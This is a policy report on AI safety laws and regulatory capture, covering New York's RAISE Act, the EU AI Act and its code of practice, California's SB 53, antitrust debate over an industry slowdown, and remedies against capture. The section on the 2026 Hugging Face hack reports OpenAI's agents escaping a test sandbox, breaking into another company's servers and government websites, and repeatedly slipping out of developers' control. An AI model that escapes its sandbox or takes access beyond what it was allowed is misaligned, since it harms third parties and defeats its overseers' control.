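New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

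Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign New York's RAISE Act until December. Trade groups had asked her to veto it. New York governors often agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year, which lets them renegotiate a text that both chambers have already approved. Press reports that month said Hochul had proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with the wording of California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September.

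New York's compromise removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It limited the main duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as in California, and postponed them until January 2027. But the legislature kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gained an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

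New York had a sensible reason to match California, because companies spend less on paperwork when they follow one set of rules in both states. That could justify using the same definitions and safety documents, but not lowering the fines. A developer can file identical reports in both states even if the fines for not filing them differ, so cutting the fines by 90 percent saved money only for companies that broke the law.

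In New York, the explicit exchange was between politicians. Legislators gave up clauses in return for Hochul's signature. Companies may have influenced her terms without offering anything. A month before she signed, Leading the Future named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target, but only evidence from Hochul's office could show whether that affected her terms.

### The AI Act and a French start-up

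In May 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Unlike a move out of California, carrying out this threat would have freed OpenAI from the law, but the company would have lost all its European customers.

OpenAI had also argued privately, in a 2022 paper to EU officials that TIME magazine published in June 2023, that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The Act's high-risk category carries heavy duties and was designed for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The final law does not automatically put general-purpose models in that category. OpenAI got what it asked for, but there was also an independent case for it, since rules written for a hiring tool are poorly suited to a model with thousands of uses. Parliament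 wrote separate duties for general-purpose models instead of leaving them out of the law.

France, Germany and Italy objected to those duties in November 2023, weeks before the negotiations ended. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had argued publicly that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and held shares in the company.

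France also had a financial interest, because its public investment bank, Bpifrance, had joined Mistral's first funding round. Critics of a federal stake in OpenAI fear this same conflict of interest. But the investment is weak evidence that the stake influenced France's position. Bpifrance's holding was small, French leaders openly wanted a European rival to the American companies, and Germany and Italy took the same position without a stake in Mistral. Cédric O was no longer a minister when he received his shares, so they are better described as a case of the revolving door than as a bargain with the French government.

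The three governments did not get what they wanted. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and to publish a summary of its training data and a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The objections may have helped confine these safety duties to the top tier. But many independent researchers also thought that the largest models deserved the strictest rules, so it is hard to call the tier itself a concession. Makers of open-source models below that tier are exempt from some of the paperwork. This exemption helped Mistral, but academics and volunteer programmers had also requested it.

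In February 2024, soon after member states approved the text of the EU's AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology companies.

### A code that needed signatures

The EU AI Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Developers had separate workshops with the lead drafters. Following the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way that it complies with the Act. This gave large developers leverage that they lacked over the Act itself, because a code that nobody signed would have been useless.

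Some clauses of the EU code became weaker. An early draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional, which angered civil-society groups. Google had objected that requiring outside testing of models went beyond the AI Act. The final code of July 2025 still requires outside testers for the most powerful models, but makes exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for qualified testers and found none. Meta still refused to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

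### The delay of 2026

That same month, Mistral's chief executive and the heads of dozens of other European companies called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules. AIAL notes that by October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation.

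Companies had asked for the delay, but the law firm Cooley also explains that the technical standards they needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready. A shorter delay might have solved that problem, and the Commission could have pressed the standards bodies to work faster, so industry pressure and the missing standards probably both contributed.

The final text entered into force on 27 July 2026. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calculates that the text postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. The text repealed nothing already in force and added two new bans. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

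The omnibus gave frontier developers little relief because it did not change the safety duties on their models, which had applied since August 2025. Their most direct gain was more time to label AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market, but the extension was four months, until 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The table compares the main requests with the results.

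| Provision | What industry asked for | What the law says |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | No such state rule | Neither state has one |
| Substitutes for California's rules | Credit for following the EU code or a federal agreement | Only federal rules on incident reports can count |
| New York's fines | A veto of the whole bill | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; originally $10 million and $30 million |
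| General-purpose models in the EU's high-risk category | Not by default | Not by default, but they have duties of their own |
| Binding EU duties on model developers | Rules on uses, not models | Binding, with safety duties for the most powerful models |
| Outside testing under the EU code | No requirement beyond the Act | Required for the most powerful models, with exceptions |
| Start of the EU's duties | A two-year pause | On time for general-purpose models; 12 or 16 months late for high-risk systems |

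Legislators in California and New York dropped the rules that could have stopped a release and kept those that require disclosure. The EU kept more of its rules, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

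### A hack that California's law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. This was close to the kind of incident that supporters of California's SB 53 had in mind, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the hack injured nobody. LawAI, a legal research institute, found that three of the law's four categories of incident did not apply. It doubted that the hack met all the conditions of the fourth, which covers models that deceive their own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

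Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the duties that applied before and during training, including security and the ability to shut a model down. It is less certain that OpenAI would have had to report the hack. The bill counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that the hack did so.

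The hack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for break-ins, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

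Newsom also changed direction. In September he signed two laws on AI auditors. One gives government credentials to auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and the other will require auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 September he also ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory outside verification, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting, all of which had appeared in some form in a bill he vetoed two years earlier.

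### The lawsuit and the inquiries

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed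 reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The suit shows that companies gain only limited protection from a narrow safety law, since older and broader laws still apply to them. But the narrow law also left Bonta's office to seek the facts by subpoena, when a wider reporting rule would have given officials some of them within days. The office alleges that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages.

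SB 53 has yet to face a real test in court. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

In Europe, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for details of their agents' break-ins, including whether any victims were in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it may open formal investigations in December or January, although a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how much the exemption covers. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and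 the Commission could argue that a test was no longer confined to a laboratory once the agents had entered another company's servers. It could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly, a duty that applies to the most powerful models already on sale.

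## Could strict safety rules be the captured outcome?

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused them of wanting to "form a cartel". Sacks wrote that insisting on their own regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". He thought Anthropic wanted strict safety rules, not weak ones, because its rivals could not bear them.

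*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Patriot Post, makes this charge in full. Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot. If Congress required federal approval for large models, the leading developers would get it and challengers would not. Experts from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund would advise the agency that grants approval. The rival most at risk would be Meta, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run. Erickson adds that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.

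### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains why established companies might want rules that keep rivals out, but it is less clear how politicians could defend such rules in public. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, suggested an answer. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to support those politicians.

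Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 brought this argument to AI. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. The investor Marc Andreessen soon applied Yandle's phrase to AI executives who called for regulation, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Both critics had their own interests, because Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and Meta was giving its models away. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects. Congress never created the licence, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

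In AI, the same person can be both the "bootlegger" who profits from a rule and the "Baptist" who supports it on moral grounds. Erickson points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and fund work on AI safety. But they were funding that work years before Anthropic existed, so they can hardly have started in order to protect their shares.

Timothy Carney, a columnist at the Washington Examiner, thinks "capture" is the wrong word. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), he describes big business as "the father of the regulations" and so has it needing no capture of them. His description doesn't fit the state laws on frontier AI very well, because legislators wrote California's first bill and New York's, and most of the large companies fought the California bill. It fits the slowdown better, which the head of a leading company proposed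 himself.

### Who would a slowdown help?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026) later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and asked governments to make other developers do the same. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and after that an understanding with authoritarian governments.

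Altman matched the pledge on evaluators the same day, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making a pledge. Lau and colleagues write that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

The companies also had money at stake. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Rival companies might not agree to anything without that assurance, but the members of a cartel would want it too.

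A law that slows every developer could work very well to keep the leaders' rivals out, but a voluntary slowdown by the leaders alone would be a poor way to do it. Erickson's column puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders halve their pace and everyone else carries on, the followers gain half a month's progress every month and catch up in eight months, or somewhat later if they learn partly by studying the leaders' models. If a law halves everyone's pace, the followers need eight months to reach the point where the leaders are today, so the gap in time doubles.

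In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without people. A limit on that process alone would mainly restrain the companies closest to achieving it, but a general limit on how fast any developer may improve its models would protect Anthropic's lead.

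### Cartel or safety measure?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

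The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), and praising a rival's essay is not obviously a promise to do anything. OpenAI's training pause is closer to what the plaintiffs allege, but it came a week after they sued, and OpenAI had its own reason to pause, since its agents had just been caught entering government websites.

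An explicit agreement to pause would face much more legal risk. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that the companies had agreed. Even a court willing to weigh the benefits might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition endangered the public.

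Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But critics such as Sacks would call that capture. They could not use antitrust law against companies that lobbied for the statute, because Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s protect lobbying for a law, even one designed to hurt competitors.

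In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous views on the question from antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance instead, such as Justice Department letters telling companies whether it would challenge a plan. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Clearer guidance might also help small companies most because, as Just Security points out, they have fewer resources for legal reviews.

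An antitrust waiver for sharing test results would do little to raise prices or delay products. One that let companies agree on release dates could do both, so the risk depends on how narrow the waiver is. Amodei asked for a narrow one, but Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators. A broad exemption could be part of a light-touch bargain in which the companies promise to slow down and the government stops enforcing competition law against them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

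Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the administration dismissed the idea.

### Do the costs fall on small companies?

The argument that safety laws, as opposed to private pacts, reflect regulatory capture depends on three claims: the costs fall hardest on small companies, the leading companies support strict rules, and the rules add too little safety to justify the lost competition.

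Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, 4 percent for one with $500 million and 40 percent for one with $50 million. But the main duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, as they would have under the House draft of June 2026, so a start-up with sales of $50 million would have few or no duties under any of them. A company below a threshold based on model size would not need approval, although Erickson's column treats such a threshold as an obstacle for start-ups.

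The European Union gives small companies less protection. Its safety duties depend on the computing power used to train a model rather than the company's revenue, so they can apply to a start-up that has raised enough money to train a large model but has sold almost nothing. More companies will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028. The Commission can raise the threshold if someone persuades it to.

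Open-weight developers of any size would struggle to comply with an order to recall a model. Amodei's plan of June 2026 would require models above a computing threshold to pass outside tests and let the government block or recall those that failed, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily afford the tests, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. A recall rule would therefore favour Anthropic's business model over Meta's. But because an open model cannot be recalled, there is also a good safety reason to test it more carefully before release.

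### Do the leaders support strict rules?

The companies' record on actual bills is less consistent than their speeches.

| Company | Stricter rules it has supported | Rules it has resisted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licences in 2023; a wider California law in 2026 | California's bills of 2024 and 2025; state AI laws in general |
| Anthropic | Government power to block unsafe models; federal audits and speed limits | Parts of California's 2024 bill, including a planned regulator |
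| Google | DeepMind's head endorsed the call to slow down | California's 2024 bill; compulsory outside testing under the EU code |

Google and OpenAI both opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill. If strict rules were a good way to shut out competitors, Google should have welcomed the bill, because it could afford to comply more easily than almost any other company. Meta also opposed it, but the capture theory predicts this, because Meta had open models to protect.

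Anthropic fits the charge best, but not perfectly. It asked California to drop its planned regulator, which a company that wanted a government gatekeeper would have had little reason to do. Its critics also disagree about what it wants. The Washington Examiner accuses it of backing new liability costs to burden rivals, while Erickson, in a column, finds it suspicious that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability.

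### Is there a matching gain in safety?

A safety rule can be good for the public even if a company that supports it also profits from it. The testing rule in this report's running example leaves society $20 billion better off. If it also drove out a challenger whose products would have been worth $5 billion to the public, the gain would still be $15 billion. The lost competition would have to be worth more than $20 billion to make the rule harmful. But if the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the rule costs more than the harm it prevents, even if no competitor leaves. People who call safety rules a moat mostly think the risk is small, and their conclusion depends more on that belief than on Anthropic's motives.

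Dickinson would rather leave new technologies to general law, such as liability for harm, which he thinks is less likely to entrench established companies. In a column, Erickson also prefers liability because it grows with what a product does. Liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the developer is worth.

Aviation shows that a government can separate safety rules from barriers to entry. Erickson notes in a column that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Congress abolished the board but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly. Amodei takes the FAA as his model. Safety certification still makes it expensive to start an aircraft manufacturer, but it does not let existing manufacturers veto a newcomer. Companies would find it much harder to use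 an AI agency against competitors if it could refuse a model only for failing a published test than if it could refuse any model it judged to be against the public interest.

### Strict in one place, lenient in another

A company can support or oppose a strict safety rule out of self-interest. Suppose a rule would cost each developer $200 million a year and drive out a rival that makes $1 billion a year in profit. A company that expects to pick up 30 percent of that profit would gain $300 million and support the rule. One that expects 10 percent would gain only $100 million and oppose it. A company that already runs the required tests would pay less than $200 million extra, so it has more reason to support the rule. Motives are therefore hard to judge, because a developer that invested in testing out of concern about safety would also profit from a rule that made everyone else do it.

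A company may also have simpler reasons for supporting regulation in general but opposing a particular bill. A general call for licensing commits it to nothing, while a bill with fines could cost it money. It may want one federal rule instead of fifty state ones, as OpenAI has argued. It may also change its mind. OpenAI asked California for wider reporting after the Hugging Face hack, and may have done so because it recognised a real gap in the law. But it was already under scrutiny, and its rivals would have had to report their incidents too.

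The best evidence of a company's sincerity would be a sacrifice that it makes and its rivals don't. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much. OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model is easier to see, although releasing it weeks after a series of break-ins might have hurt the company more than withholding it.

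The details of a company's lobbying also help show whether it wants to exclude rivals. A company that did would oppose exemptions for small firms, or ask for a threshold just low enough to cover its nearest challenger. Amodei has instead said that rules should reduce hurdles for smaller companies away from the frontier, according to Lawfare. Falling behind would be a harder test of Anthropic's motives, because a speed limit on every developer would then protect another company's lead, and Anthropic's continued support would be difficult to explain as self-interest. Internal messages about which competitors could not afford to comply with a rule would be evidence of an intent to exclude them. The subscribers' lawsuit could reveal such messages if a judge lets it proceed, because the companies would have to hand over documents about their talks with one another.

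## What would make a harmful bargain harder to strike?

A light-touch bargain fails if companies cannot make the transfer, if officials cannot grant the concession, or if the two sides cannot make one depend on the other. Remedies exist for each part, but all have drawbacks, and there is little evidence for most of them.

### Payments that nobody negotiates

Congress could replace negotiated payments with a general tax. If every AI company owed the same share of its revenue by law, a president could not negotiate the rate with one chief executive, as Trump did with Jensen Huang. Companies would lobby Congress over the rate instead, and the Treasury would still gain from higher sales. But a company could not offer a tax it already owed in exchange for lighter rules.

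Limits on gifts are harder to write. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had been to dinners that stretched the existing limits "to their broadest definition". The Supreme Court's rulings on campaign money also prevent most limits on super PACs. Congress probably has more freedom to restrict gifts to a president's building projects, since those gifts don't fund election campaigns.

If the government takes shares in AI companies, an independent fund could hold them as non-voting shares, which would make it harder for officials to use the stake for their own ends. The fund would still gain from lighter safety rules unless it swapped its AI shares for shares in the whole stock market. In the earlier example, dropping the testing rule saves the developers $10 billion and causes $30 billion of expected harm. If half of that harm fell on other American companies, then for every 1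 percent of the market it owned, the fund would gain $100 million from the savings and lose $150 million from the harm. But citizens would then own much less of the AI industry, and the fund was meant to give them a stake in it.

Blocking a payment does not necessarily save the rule, as Nvidia's unpaid-for H20 licences show.

### Concessions that are harder to grant

Officials cannot trade away a duty if the statute gives them no power to waive it. But a fixed duty can quickly become outdated. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many rules defined frontier models by thresholds that would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at the end. He would regulate companies instead of models, because companies change more slowly.

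A statute that allows waivers could require officials to publish their reasons for granting them. A court or a rival company could then challenge those reasons, but the requirement would also slow down harmless waivers. Officials can also usually find a respectable reason. Alexander Love found that agencies often cite public comments to build a record for court, which suggests that some published reasons would be mainly a legal defence.

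Expiry dates should apply to the waiver, not the duty, so that protection returns if nobody acts. However, they have a poor record. Michael Madigan's office used one to keep an electricity company coming back to the legislature, and Congress has extended the cap on nuclear liability, which was meant to be temporary, five times. If one official can renew a waiver, that official can ask for something in return each time it expires.

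Liability is useful because it doesn't depend on officials. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies deciding how carefully to check the AI they deploy. A company pays the full cost of its checks but gets only part of the benefit, and its share shrinks when liability is weak. If it gets a fifth, it will stop checking when another $1 million of tests would prevent $5 million of harm. A deal that leaves liability intact keeps that share from falling further. The 1998 tobacco settlement, for example, preserved smokers' right to sue. Liability remains a weaker safeguard against a catastrophe.

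### Separating the money from the decision

Disclosure of meetings and payments is cheap, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted it would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another was more hopeful and called two American disclosure laws, on lobbying and on agents of foreign governments, effective and strictly enforced.

A cooling-off period stops officials from taking a job with a company soon after regulating it. But it makes government work less attractive to the people who understand AI best, so Wei and colleagues also suggest better pay and training for regulators. They add that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

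Keeping officials and companies apart also makes it harder for them to find cheap solutions together. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study of 96 Australian agencies. The agencies that cooperated with companies instead of prosecuting them tended to oversee a few companies in one industry, send the same inspectors back, and hire from the industry. Those conditions help the two sides find such solutions, but they also give corruption time to develop. Rotating inspectors makes both less likely. Frontier AI has few companies and a small pool of experts, so its regulators will probably face this problem whatever the law says.

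Governments can also assign collecting money and deciding about safety to separate bodies, as the US Interior Department did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for AI testing. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from companies, choose the evaluator for each job and pay it. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

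The main model for this scheme is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which is funded by fees that companies must pay by law. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors became far more honest when factories no longer chose or paid them, also supports the idea. But the scheme needs legislation, and its administrator would be under the body that approves evaluators, so the two would not be fully separate.

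### Officials who can check for themselves

A regulator with its own experts and computers depends less on what companies tell it. Wei and colleagues call for public AI infrastructure, full funding for the federal standards agency NIST, and money from outside the industry for universities, think tanks and auditors. One of their interviewees recalled asking a small circle of corporate critics at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and said that a large share had.

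Ball doubts that Congress would pay for enough of this. The office that enforces chip export controls has outdated computers and too little money, even though the controls have often had support from both parties. He concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes recruited able staff, so low government pay is not a complete barrier.

### Adding a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the benefits of cooperation while making corrupt deals harder to strike. They start from a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company must reduce its sulphur pollution and an agency chooses how strictly to enforce the rules. The model's figures are illustrative.

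| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company honours the rule's purpose | 100 tons removed; company pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; company pays $4 million |
| Company cheats | 50 tons removed; company pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; company pays $3 million |

If the company and the agency deal with each other year after year, each can punish the other later for cheating, so they can settle on cooperation, which removes 100 tons of sulphur for $2 million. But if the company wins over the agency's staff, it can cheat every year without punishment, saving $1 million and putting 50 more tons into the air.

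To prevent capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public-interest group three powers. It could see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute the company on the same terms as the regulator. Suppose lighter rules would save the company $1 million a year, and winning over the regulator would cost $600,000 a year. The company would come out ahead. If it also had to win over the group for another $600,000, it would spend $1.2 million, more than it would save.

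This arithmetic would not protect an AI rule that costs developers $10 billion, because they could outspend any campaign group. Ayres and Braithwaite also rely on some activists refusing any offer. If several groups have these powers and one cannot be bought, any money the company spends on buying the others is wasted.

They rely on competition to keep the group itself in check. Members who can see the details of each deal can vote out leaders who sell them out, and a rival group can try to replace the existing one. They compare this to a market where the only one or two sellers may keep prices low because they fear a newcomer.

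Groups can also be too hostile. One that attacks a cooperative company over technicalities could push the company back to cheating and the regulator back to strict enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that groups behave this way mostly because they are shut out, and that those with real influence prefer results to gestures. The evidence is thin. Most Australian states had introduced something similar for workplace safety, with elected union representatives who could accompany inspectors and pursue enforcement themselves. But Scholz compared 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by complaints, which weak enforcement might itself cause, and that filing a complaint is a much smaller role than taking part in negotiations.

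They call their case purely theoretical, and critics think it is too optimistic. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. *Empowering Stakeholders* proposes trying such collaboration one facility at a time, and only where representatives are accountable to the people they represent.

For frontier AI, the group would need its own technical experts and access to secrets about model security, and each extra person who knows those secrets makes a leak more likely. Choosing the group would also be hard. Some AI safety groups get money from people who have invested in Anthropic. A developer's employees know its models well and could elect a representative, as factory workers do, but many of them own its shares.

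### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball's own proposal is a public trade. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write safety standards and do yearly audits of the developers that chose to join it. In return, people harmed when someone misused a certified developer's model could not sue the developer. People could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its model had escaped during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. All three parts of a light-touch bargain would be public: the developer's promise to meet a standard, the government's limit on lawsuits, and the statute that connects the two.

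Ball prefers several private bodies to a central regulator, which he thinks would be easier to capture. The regulator's staff would tend to defer to companies that knew more than they did. Other groups whose interests AI threatens could also use the regulator as a "chokepoint". Lawyers, for example, could press it to require that a licensed lawyer review an AI system's legal work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such disputes. With several private bodies, a developer could leave one whose rules had become needlessly expensive. But his commission would also be a single target for pressure, although he would give it narrow powers and have it judge applicants mainly on technical ability.

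One objection is that developers could also leave a body because it was strict. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that could not get a top rating for their securities from one agency went to another.

As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $100 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer will choose the lenient body unless the chance of revocation is above 10 percent a year. The commission might also hesitate to act if most of the leading developers used the same body, because revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once.

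The other objection is that Ball's plan would remove the protection that lawsuits provide. He replies that phone and electricity companies do not pay for their customers' crimes, and that juries award very different sums for similar harms. Only about half of the compensation awarded in American injury cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine programme pays people who can't sue, and Ball's plan includes no compensation fund. He also suggests a milder version that would protect developers only when the damage was below a limit, such as $500 million.

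Legislators have so far been wary of the trade. California's SB 813 originally gave legal immunity for harm from AI that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Kalkar and colleagues mention no immunity in their summary of the final version, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 along with another auditing law. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group opposed them because they would add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

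From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have a yearly audit by someone financially independent of them, without offering them anything in return. By contrast, the House draft of June 2026 would have protected evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would have removed one of the few penalties for careless evaluation.

### Bargains worth making

Some exchanges between companies and governments leave the public better off. Ball supports one that other scholars have suggested, in which the government speeds up permits for large data centres that adopt strict cybersecurity. The companies can build sooner, AI models become harder to steal, and no AI safety rule becomes weaker.

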